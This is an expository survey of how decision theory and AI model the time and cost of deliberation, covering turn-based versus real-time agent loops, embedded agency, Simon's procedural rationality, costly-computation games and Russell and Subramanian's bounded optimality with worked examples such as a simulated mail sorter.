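# Deliberation time and computational cost as events inside the agent's environment

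## The assumption that thinking is free and takes no time

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, or a program that trades shares. Deliberation is the process by which an agent weighs possible actions and chooses one. It takes time and energy, and it happens in a brain or on a computer. Standard models of rational choice leave all of this out. They define the best action given what the agent knows and wants, as if finding that action took no time or energy. Theorists have added deliberation to their models in three main ways: as a cost, as a delay, and as a physical event in the agent's environment.

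### The loop of percept and action

In the standard model, the environment is everything outside the agent that it can perceive or affect. A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of percepts. Russell and Norvig (1995) explain in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, that utility is a number expressing how desirable a state of the world or a sequence of states is. An agent rarely knows exactly what its action will bring about, so it uses expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 70 per cent chance of a result worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of a result worth nothing has an expected utility of 7. A rational agent, in the standard sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

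The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* has a toy example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The cleaner repeats this loop of perceiving and acting.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote this loop down in a very bare form. Agent and environment interact in numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent's policy p produces an action, and the environment q answers with a percept, part of which is a reward. The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

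V(p) = Σ μ(q) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all the environments q the agent might be in, μ(q) is the probability of each, and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards p collects there over m cycles. The best policy is the one with the highest V. The subscripts count exchanges between agent and environment, not seconds, and no term represents the time p spends on a cycle. Two machines that produce the same actions therefore have the same value, even if one takes a microsecond to find each action and the other takes a century.

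Russell and Norvig's first edition contains a short program for simulating any agent in any environment. The program repeats three steps: give each agent its percept, run each agent's program on that percept to get an action, then update the environment. The second step is an ordinary function call, so the simulation stands still until the agent's program returns an answer. The assumption that thinking is free is easy to overlook in this code because it follows from the order of the steps and is never stated.

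Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share one tape for actions and another for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The agent's thinking therefore takes no time in the world and leaves no trace there except through the resulting action. A model with this separation is called a Cartesian formalism, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of Hutter's theory, describes the standard model as a turn-based game between two players and notes that it is implicitly dualistic, since a real agent is inside its environment.

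### Turn-based and real-time interaction

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers observe in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* that, under this arrangement, each machine is in effect suspended while the other computes. The two machines have separate clocks and interact only when a percept or an action passes between them.

In the turn-based model, the agent cannot know how long it has waited. It stops when it has written its action and resumes when the next percept appears on the tape. Nothing on the tape records the gap, so the agent cannot tell whether the percept took a second or a billion years to arrive. Zimmermann and his co-authors distinguish adaptation, which is finding a better action for the same situation by learning from past observations, from self-improvement, which is finding the same action more quickly by changing one's own inner workings. Only adaptation can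 raise an agent's score in this model. If a programmer rewrites a chess program to find the same moves in a tenth of the time, its score stays the same.

Zimmermann and colleagues instead run the agent and the environment on one clock. They replace the Turing machines with Moore machines, which have a finite number of internal states and read one symbol and emit one symbol in every cycle. Each machine's output becomes the other's input one cycle later. An agent may still spend fifty cycles on a hard calculation, but during that time the environment keeps changing and keeps receiving the agent's last output, or whatever provisional output the agent emits meanwhile. The environment is bound by the same clock, so it cannot take longer and longer to produce its next percept. A shared clock makes it possible to measure the trade-off between the quality of an action and the time it takes to find.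 Zimmermann and colleagues hold that this trade-off cannot even be formulated in other frameworks.

A turn-based model can represent a delay between observing and acting, but the modeller has to write the delay into the environment by hand. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) proves that turn-based and real-time interaction can each be translated into the other. To express real-time interaction in a turn-based model, the modeller adds the previously chosen action to the environment's state and lets that action take effect while the policy picks the next one. For the reverse translation, the modeller adds a marker for whose turn it is and lets the environment advance only on every second step. In the first translation, the delay is always exactly one step, so an agent that finishes early gains nothing. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) removes this restriction. The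 environment advances at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a default such as doing nothing, and the agent decides how many intervals a given computation will take.

Papers in this literature use "synchronous" in opposite senses. Zimmermann and his co-authors use it for interaction on a shared clock, and call taking turns "locally synchronous". *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses it for environments that wait for the agent. Ramstedt and Pal's terms, "turn-based" and "real-time", avoid this confusion.

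Schneider et al. also present the two loops as short algorithms that differ by only a few lines. The turn-based loop waits for the agent's action before the state changes, whereas the real-time loop waits for a fixed interval, checks whether an action is ready, and applies a null action if it is not. If the interval is long enough, the real-time loop becomes the turn-based one. The turn-based model is therefore a good approximation wherever the world is slow compared with the agent's thinking. It fits much of current practice, because developers train agents based on language models largely on tasks such as coding, where the files stay the same until the agent changes them. Some systems mix the two models. In *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing such agents, the simulated clock runs while the agent works on a request and stops while the system waits for the user's next message.

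### Price, delay and physical event

A traveller in a taxi has to choose between two routes to the airport, the motorway and the back streets. She studies the map on her phone while the driver waits with the meter running. The idealised model omits the studying, and she takes the route with the highest expected utility given what the map shows.

Suppose thinking costs money but has no other effect. The meter adds 50 cents a minute, the traffic is the same after ten minutes as before, and the plane will wait. If she expects two more minutes with the map to save her three euros on the fare, she should keep looking, because they cost only one euro. If she expects them to save 40 cents, she should go. In a model of this kind, the modeller subtracts a penalty for computation from the utility of the eventual action, so an agent can think too much as well as too little. Russell and Norvig call an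 environment "semidynamic" if it doesn't change as time passes but the agent's score does, and their example is chess with a clock. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind to learning programs that play video games. The programs receive rewards adjusted for how much they compute, and they can change how often they process an observation and choose a move. On the same training budget, they did better on 75 per cent of the games in a standard collection.

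Traffic can also change while she thinks. At ten to five the back streets are the better route, but a football match ends at five and they start to fill. By the time she has chosen them and told the driver, the motorway is better. A fixed penalty per minute of thought cannot produce this result, because it lowers the value of both routes equally and never changes which is best. The effect of thinking for a minute also depends on what is happening outside the taxi. A minute's delay may make almost no difference at midnight, but it may make her miss her flight if check-in is about to close. Delay can even help, if the police clear an accident from the motorway in the meantime. A modeller could use a penalty that varies by minute and by route, but would first have to work out how the delay affects the world in order to set it.

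When thinking takes time, an agent that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. Russell and Norvig make this point about environments they call "dynamic", such as taxi driving. By the time the agent does decide, the state it was reasoning about may have changed, which Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem.

In both versions so far, the traveller's thinking uses up money or minutes. A third version also treats it as a physical event in the taxi. Using the map drains the battery of the phone that holds her boarding pass. The driver notices that she doesn't know the city and suggests a longer route. A phone call interrupts her thinking. Her thinking now has effects besides those of the route she chooses, and things around her can disturb it. A model that includes only a charge or a delay for thinking can't account for a dead phone or a driver who has guessed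 her intentions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents, uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about the brain he is using. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts, and her choosing is an event in it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version, in which the agent is a machine that the environment's own rules run step by step. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours, is one such environment. Each step of the agent's computation in this kind of model is already a change in the state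 of the world, so nobody has to add computational cost separately.

### Why theorists adopted the idealisation

Theorists had good reason to leave deliberation out, because doing so separates what an agent should do from how it finds that out. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with the square-root key on a calculator. One can specify the right answer completely (a positive number whose square is the number entered, to 15 decimal places) without mentioning any method, and then look for a compact program that meets the specification. Without the specification, one could not check whether the program was correct. Bounded optimality addresses the further question of which program does best on a given machine.

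Unlimited computing power would solve chess, but Hutter observes that it would not solve driving a car or surviving in nature, because defining those problems precisely is already a challenge. He intends his universal agent, AIXI, as such a definition, and attributes its elegance to separating two kinds of efficiency: how much an agent must observe and how long it must compute. The two can differ greatly in code-breaking. A public encryption key contains, in principle, everything needed to read the message, so an agent has very little left to learn from observation, but extracting the secret from the key may take longer than anyone can wait.

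The separation also makes theorems possible. Hutter reports, for example, that no other predictor does at least as well as Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The comparison covers slow and fast predictors alike because it is based only on the quality of their predictions.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a historical example from chess. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could ever play the game. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play it perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. No computer could carry out that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what kind of work a chess program had to do.

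The article also warns that a theorist using this method may simplify away the very thing that was confusing. Its example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the theorist lets the agent simulate the successor exactly, the problem looks solved, but the agent must then be larger than anything it builds, and the theorist has left out the question of how it could judge a successor that it cannot simulate. A theorist may also put the confusion into a term that nobody can calculate, as the article shows with the Cartesian barrier, which lets only percepts and actions cross between agent and world. With that barrier and unlimited computing power, a short program is enough to specify an agent that pursues reward with superhuman skill. Nobody knows how to write such a program once the agent can drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist can add a term for the value of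 whatever the agent does to its own hardware, but still can't write the program without a way to calculate that term.

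## Rational choices and rational ways of deciding

Nobody could build the perfect chess player that Shannon described, but people and programs still have to choose moves, and some ways of choosing are better than others. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), gave economists separate terms for a rational choice and a rational way of choosing. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the situation the agent is in. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, a gambler who picks the winning horse at random makes a good choice without deliberating well, and a careful doctor can deliberate well but still reach the wrong diagnosis because the symptoms are misleading.

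Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and nutritional contents of the available foods, the goal determines the answer, regardless of the chooser's psychology. Procedural rationality concerns how to find that diet and how much computation different methods need.

The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, shows the difference between a rational choice and a rational way of deciding. A computer that checks a billion routes a second needs about two years to check every route through 20 cities, and almost ten million years for 25. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. Mathematicians have since devised better methods that find the shortest route through thousands of cities,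 improving the procedure without changing which route is shortest.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, a word he made from "satisfy" and "suffice". The agent sets an aspiration level, a standard an option must meet, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A woman selling her house might decide to accept the first offer of at least 300,000 euros, and lower that figure if a month passes without one. She doesn't need a list of all possible buyers or probabilities for what they would pay. Simon reports that expert chess players work similarly, seldom considering as many as 100 branches of the tree of possible moves. They judge whether a move is good enough by what they hope to get from the position, and adjust that hope as they learn more about the position.

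Simon also counted it as satisficing to simplify a problem until it can be solved exactly. He and his colleagues once needed a rule for setting a factory's monthly production level. The general method for such problems required far too much computation, so they assumed that costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to calculate. They didn't believe that real costs were quadratic, and expected only that the best plan under this assumption would be a good one for the real factory.

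Schut and Wooldridge (2001) explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that the mathematician I. J. Good called classical rationality "type I" and proposed a "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. If the woman selling her house followed Good, she would turn down an offer only when she expected the improvement from waiting to exceed the cost of waiting. She would therefore need to estimate both, whereas a satisficer needs only a threshold.

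### Games in which the players choose programs

Type II rationality counts the computation used to reach a decision against the decision's value. Game theorists have developed this idea in most detail, and *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces two approaches in their work. Ariel Rubinstein penalised players for complex computation, while Abraham Neyman imposed no penalty but limited how much they could compute. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) generalises Rubinstein's approach.

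In their games, each player chooses a Turing machine instead of choosing an action. The machine reads the player's private information, called the player's type, and prints an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, which may stand for running time, memory, or the length of the program. Player i's utility then has the form

uᵢ(t, a, c)

where t lists the types, a the actions and c the complexities of all the players' machines. In the simplest case, utility is the payoff from the game minus a charge for the player's own computation. The general form also covers a player who cares only about finishing before a rival.

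Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a bet in which a single player is given a random odd number and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns her 2 dollars and a wrong one costs her 1,000, but she can decline to answer and take 1 dollar. If computing is free, she should always work out the answer, however long the number. In their worked version, the number has about 30 decimal digits, short computations are free, and any computation long enough to test the number costs 2 dollars. About 3 per cent of odd numbers of that size are prime, so her main options compare as follows.

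| Program | Expected payoff | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test the number and answer correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Say "not prime" without testing | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |

She should decline. Testing would be worthwhile only if the charge were less than 1. Guessing would be worthwhile only if her probability of being wrong, p, were less than 1 in 1,002, because 2(1 − p) − 1,000p must exceed 1. A fast test that errs once in a million numbers would easily meet this standard, with an expected payoff of about 1.999 before any charge. A laptop can run such a test on a 30-digit number almost instantly, so the charge of 2 better describes someone working by hand.

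Computational costs can also eliminate a game's equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. Without computational costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. If both players randomise evenly, each expects 0 from the game and −2 after the deduction. A player who switches to always playing rock still expects 0 from the game but has only 1 point deducted. Nobody randomises in equilibrium, because against any opponent some fixed move does at least as well as a random mixture and has a smaller deduction. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to the move that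 beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

The result does not depend on a special penalty for randomising. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty, that further steps lower a player's payoff, and that the players randomise by tossing a fair coin. T tosses produce 2^T equally likely sequences, which cannot be divided equally among three moves. A player can toss twice, assign one move to each of three results and toss again on the fourth, but there is no limit on how many tosses this may take. If she stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the three moves are so close to equally likely that her opponent can gain almost nothing by exploiting the difference. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising carries no penalty, even if other computation does, provided that the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, there are finitely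 many types, and a machine can compute the payoffs.

### Is procedural rationality just one more cost?

If computation counts against an agent's utility, Simon's distinction may seem unnecessary, because a procedurally rational agent would be a substantively rational one that also weighs the time and effort of thinking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian version of this view. Bayesians traditionally hold that a rational agent never refuses free information. If someone seems to do better by ignoring information, they conclude that learning it has a hidden cost, and that the agent faces an ordinary trade-off once that cost is made explicit. Doyle's *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992) predicted that the economic theory of rationality would become as important as logic for building machines that reason.

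This approach explains why people often cooperate in experiments where they play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −5. If thinking doesn't reduce the players' payoffs, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Both should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

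Halpern and Pass explain this with a small penalty for using memory. A player who follows "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, which requires no memory if that move arrives as an input. The best reply is to play tit for tat until the final round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires counting the rounds. If rewards shrink by 10 per cent a round and the game lasts 50 rounds, those 2 points are worth about 0.01 at the start. A memory penalty of that size is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds. If the counter changes how they play, the effort of remembering the round number probably affected their choices without it.

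Such tests matter because a theorist who can freely choose the penalties for computation can explain any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they can turn any computable strategies into an equilibrium by attaching a large enough penalty to switching. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort. That is true, but the explanation can be tested only if someone measures the effort independently of the behaviour.

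Adding the cost of thinking to an otherwise standard model also creates a difficulty. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter, considers an agent who can turn left, turn right, or calculate which turn is better and then make it. Suppose left is worth 10, right is worth 7 and calculating subtracts 1. Calculating and then turning left is worth 9, so it is better to turn left at once. The same is true for any numbers, because calculating always leads to one of the two turns and always subtracts something. The standard model therefore implies that an agent should never calculate, because it assumes the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

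A theory that gives thinking a value has to let the agent be uncertain about mathematics. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, do this with "impossible" states, in which, for example, a composite number counts as prime. The agent can then have beliefs about whether a program's answer is correct and how long the program will run. In one version of the bet, a correct answer earns 10, declining earns 1, and the agent loses 10 if the program runs for more than about a million steps. Suppose she is sure that the program gives correct answers and thinks it has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it is worth 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7, so she should run it. She should decline only if she puts that chance below one in ten.

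This extension also puts a value on information that only makes a problem easier. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number worth a million dollars, locked in a safe whose combination is a string of 40 ones and zeros. An agent with time to try about a million combinations has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, so her attempt is worth about a dollar. If someone tells her the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining combination and is certain to open it. The usual definition of the value of information gives those digits no value, because they do not change the probability of any secret number, but a definition that includes computational cost values them at almost a million dollars.

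So the economists' approach can represent a good deal of what Simon wanted from a theory of procedures. Its weak point is the source of its numbers. The agent in the bet needed a probability that the program would finish in time, and often the only way to find out how long a computation takes is to run it. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass assume that the players know every machine's computational cost and that choosing the best machine adds no cost of its own. They consider this reasonable for players with enough experience of the machines, but acknowledge that estimating a running time is itself a computation that may be costly. Including that cost in the theory too could lead to an infinite regress.

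The agent may not know all its options either. Halpern and Pass give the example of a chess player who must think up promising lines of play before comparing them. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) drops the usual assumption that a decision-maker has a complete and correct model of the decision, and studies decision trees that grow in ways nobody can fully model beforehand.

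Simon anticipated the economists' argument. He accepted that satisficing can be formally described as maximising with a cost of computation, but he thought the task had still changed in an important way, because it was now to devise workable procedures for making reasonable choices. In *Simplifying Herbert Simon*, Sent (2005) argues that economists misrepresented Simon's ideas when they used them to strengthen mainstream theory.

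Each side is right about different cases. An engineer who has timed a chess program on ten thousand positions can weigh its thinking time like any other consequence of running it, and can ask the question of bounded optimality, which is what program is best for the machine. A mathematician starting on an unsolved problem doesn't know whether it will take a week or a lifetime, or which methods she will think of on the way. An observer who knew these things could work out the best use of her time, but she needs a way to proceed without knowing them.

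### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists have adopted the economists' approach to study the mind. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, researchers model the mind as doing as well as it can within the limits of human thinking. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe how researchers have applied this idea to planning, the choice between mental strategies, and memory. In one model of memory, the feeling of knowing a forgotten name helps a person decide whether to keep searching or give up.

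Others have used the same approach to train language models. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for written reasoning according to the formula

reward = log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − γ × length

Here P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning, and γ is the penalty for each token. If γ is 0.01, reasoning that raises the probability of a correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent is worth up to 138 tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 90 to 99 per cent is worth only 9. Models trained in this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

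This method partly answers the objection about unknown costs. The trainers know the correct answers and can count the tokens afterwards, so the model never has to calculate the value of its reasoning beforehand. It learns from many examples how much reasoning tends to help, but what it learns is reliable only for problems like those in its training.

Oh and Gobet return to something closer to Simon's approach. They base their algorithms on psychologists' accounts of how people judge a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before starting work. They are concerned that language models often begin reasoning without this step, and they cite a finding that models which start with a poor approach seldom recover and lose almost 20 per cent in accuracy. They have not tested whether their design would help.

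### What a price leaves out

Halpern and Pass's games are turn-based. Even in the version where machines exchange messages, play runs in stages, and a message sent in one stage arrives by the start of the next, however much computation the machine used to write it.

Schut and Wooldridge give a medical example in which the delay itself matters. MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, could not reach a decision until a laboratory had identified the bacteria, even if that took 48 hours. Doctors often have to act sooner, on the first signs of growth in the sample. A penalty for each hour of delay would help no more here than in the taxi example, because by the third day the patient may need a different treatment.

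## Agent function, agent program and bounded optimality

MYCIN's advice came late because the program had to wait for laboratory results, but a program can also be late because it is still computing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. They propose looking instead for the program that performs best in its environment, delays included, among all those a given machine can run. To make this idea exact, they first separate an agent's behaviour from the program and machine that produce it.

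### Functions, programs and machines

An agent function, like a policy in the standard model, assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. The only difference is that Russell and Subramanian index the history by clock ticks, so the function has to supply an action at every tick, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. Until it finishes, the agent takes a null action, such as doing nothing or carrying on as before.

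The architecture, M, is the machine, and the agent program, l, is the code that runs on it. In each tick the machine takes the program, the program's internal state i and the current percept o. It carries out a limited number of instructions and produces a new internal state and an action:

M(l, i, o) = (i′, a)

Repeating this step from the program's initial state gives an action for every percept history. The program and machine together therefore determine an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). The action at a given tick need not respond to the latest percept. For example, a robot that needs forty ticks to recognise a red light brakes forty ticks after the light appears, even if it has since turned green.

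Russell drew the same distinction in the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of his textbook with Norvig. In the first edition they described an "ideal mapping" from percept sequences to actions and a program that implements it, and by the third edition they called the mapping the "agent function". The program can be much smaller than a table of the function. A vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares has four possible percepts, so a table of its actions after every history of up to ten percepts has about 1.4 million entries, but a three-line program produces the same behaviour. In the third edition they calculate that a table for one hour of taxi driving with a single camera would need more than 10^250,000,000,000 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

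The same edition includes an exercise on whether doubling the machine's speed changes the agent function if the program stays the same. It usually does in a real-time model such as Russell and Subramanian's, because the faster machine acts sooner, but it does not in a turn-based model.

Some agent functions are beyond a given machine. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program produces it on that machine:

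Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is much more demanding than computability, because it requires a program on this machine to produce each output at the right tick, whereas computability requires only that some program eventually return the right output.

Their example is a personal computer playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. The optimal agent function is the one that scores the most points on average. A programmer can easily write a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and picks the minimax move, the one with the best guaranteed result however well the opponent replies. The program is correct, but no computer could finish the search in the time allowed. A player who runs out of time loses, and the program keeps searching regardless of the clock. Its agent function therefore consists of null actions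 throughout the game, and it loses every game without moving a piece.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer might aim for. Perfect rationality requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. Such an agent's function f maximises V(f, **E**), where **E** is the set of environments it may face. V is the average utility of the histories that f produces in those environments, weighted by the probability of each environment. The maximum is over all agent functions, and in most interesting environments the best one is not feasible.

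A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began deliberating. The chess program that searches to the end has this property. Russell and Subramanian think that AI researchers had mostly aimed for calculative rationality and then tried to reduce the delay with faster methods and approximations. They suspect, but do not prove, that programs designed this way are a bad starting point when time matters.

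Metalevel rationality accounts for the time and computation that deliberation uses. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. If it had three minutes for a chess move, it would examine whichever lines of play led it to the best move it could find in that time. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality. But choosing which lines to examine also takes computation, which the standard doesn't count, and this choice is often harder than the original problem. The agent might also find the best move by luck, in that another minute of search would have led it to choose a different one.

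Bounded optimality applies to programs instead of actions or deliberations:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

Here V(l, M, **E**) is the value of the agent function that l produces on M, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest value. Hutter's formula for the value of a policy also averages over environments, but its cycles have no fixed length. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, a slower program produces a different, usually worse, history of the world. That history includes any time the program spends deciding what to compute, so the program's value already reflects the effects of that time.

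Some program always meets this standard. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, which can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. A small fraction of these play legal chess, and one or more of those have the best expected score under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

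Game theorists had already proved results of this kind. In Neyman's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the limit is on memory instead of speed. Each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states, and if that limit is low enough relative to the number of rounds, the players can cooperate almost throughout in equilibrium. Moral philosophers also moved from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules for acting, though not because the right act was hard to compute. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should select its doctoral students. Dennett concluded that the best procedure might be inelegant and explain nothing, and the same could be true of the best chess program.

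### Three procedures and three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program for a simple class of machines. The agent faces a series of separate decisions with a set of ready-made procedures. Each procedure takes a known time to recommend an action and has a quality, which is the expected reward if the agent takes that action at once. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

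The example uses three procedures, written as (quality, seconds): r₁ = (0.2, 2), r₂ = (0.5, 5) and r₃ = (0.7, 7). The table gives the value of several programs in three separate cases: the deadline is at 6 seconds, each second reduces the value by 0.05, or the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

| Program | Deadline at 6 s | Charge of 0.05 per second | Deadline between 0 and 10 s |
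|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| r₁, then r₂ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| r₁, then r₂, then r₃ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the deadline is known, the best program always runs only the best procedure that finishes in time, which here is r₂. Running r₁ first as a precaution would make r₂ finish a second too late.

With a fixed charge per second, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the charge. Each procedure's quality in this example is a tenth of its running time, so r₃ is best at any charge below 0.1, such as 0.05, and above 0.1 none of the three is worth running. r₂ is the best procedure for the six-second deadline, but no charge makes it better than both of the others, so a designer could not replace the deadline with a charge per second and still get the right program.

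Russell and Subramanian point out that a fixed loss of utility per second is only an approximation, because utilities have a finite range and the loss cannot continue forever. The approximation is good enough for short consultations with a lawyer or for keeping a taxi waiting.

The uncertain deadline is the only case in which a list of several procedures can be better than one. Suppose the agent runs all three in order. If the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds, the agent has no recommendation and gets nothing. If it falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which has a probability of 0.5, the agent follows r₁. If it falls later, which has a probability of 0.3, the agent follows r₂, because r₃ would not finish until second 14. The list is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as running r₂ alone (0.5 × 0.5).

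The tie arises because the expected gain and expected loss from starting with r₁ both happen to be 0.06. The agent gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, when it would otherwise have nothing, and loses 0.3 if the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, when r₂ run alone would already have finished. If r₁ took one second instead of two, r₁ followed by r₂ would be worth 0.30, more than any procedure run alone.

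This analysis assumes that the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can act on it at once. Russell and Subramanian leave out the harder case, in which there is no signal. Their example of that case is a researcher who could publish a paper now or improve it further, at the risk that someone else publishes first.

### A simulated mail sorter

A letter-sorting machine has to scan each letter's postcode and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, and the arrival time is uncertain. A correct bin is worth 1 and a wrong bin 0. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which takes no time and is worth at least as much as a wrong bin. An existing sorter used a single neural network to read the codes, and Russell and Subramanian used simulations to test whether a sequence of networks would do better.

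They gave the designer 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). A one-second network is then right 59 per cent of the time, a three-second network 93 per cent and a five-second network 99 per cent, so running longer than that adds very little accuracy. The time between letters varied randomly around a mean that changed between simulation runs.

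To find the best sequence, the designer can put the procedures in order of increasing quality, because a worse answer that arrives after a better one is useless and delays the rest. The designer then has to choose which procedures to include, and 40 networks still allow about a trillion combinations. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences from the best shorter ones. The number of steps grows as n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. For these networks, n²L is about 1.3 million.

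They compared the resulting sequence with three designs that used one network each. The first used the best single network for the given rate of letters. The second used the network that would finish before the next letter in half of cases, and the third used the one that would do so in 90 per cent. All four designs could reject a letter if no network had finished. They measured utility per second, which combines accuracy, rejected letters and speed.

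The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. At this and slower rates, the sequence did better mostly because it rejected fewer letters, since a short network had usually produced an answer before the longer one finished. The design that finished half the time was as good as the best single network when letters arrived every second or two, but far worse when the average gap exceeded five seconds. With those longer gaps, it used a long network that was hardly more accurate than a five-second one and missed half of the letters. The 90 per cent design did badly with rapid arrivals but matched the best single network when the average gap exceeded four seconds.

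In a second experiment, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap at 20 seconds and changed how much the gaps varied. The sequence performed about as well when the gaps varied more, and its lead over the best single network grew. They infer that an agent in an unpredictable world should have a range of default responses, from crude and fast to careful and slow. The size of the gain depends on an accuracy curve that they assumed rather than measured, and on the warning before every deadline. The 7 per cent figure therefore illustrates what a better program can gain on the same machine, but it is not an estimate for post offices.

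A real designer would also have to learn how good the procedures are. Russell and Subramanian prove that small errors in learning lead to small losses. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, then with high probability the program built from them is within ε + 2δ of the optimum. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.04.

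### Allowing for a faster machine

For programs more complex than a list of procedures, Russell and Subramanian expect exact bounded optimality to be very hard to achieve. They therefore define a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a fixed number k such that l, on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any other program l′ on the original machine, once the problems are hard enough:

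V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every l′ and every n > n₀

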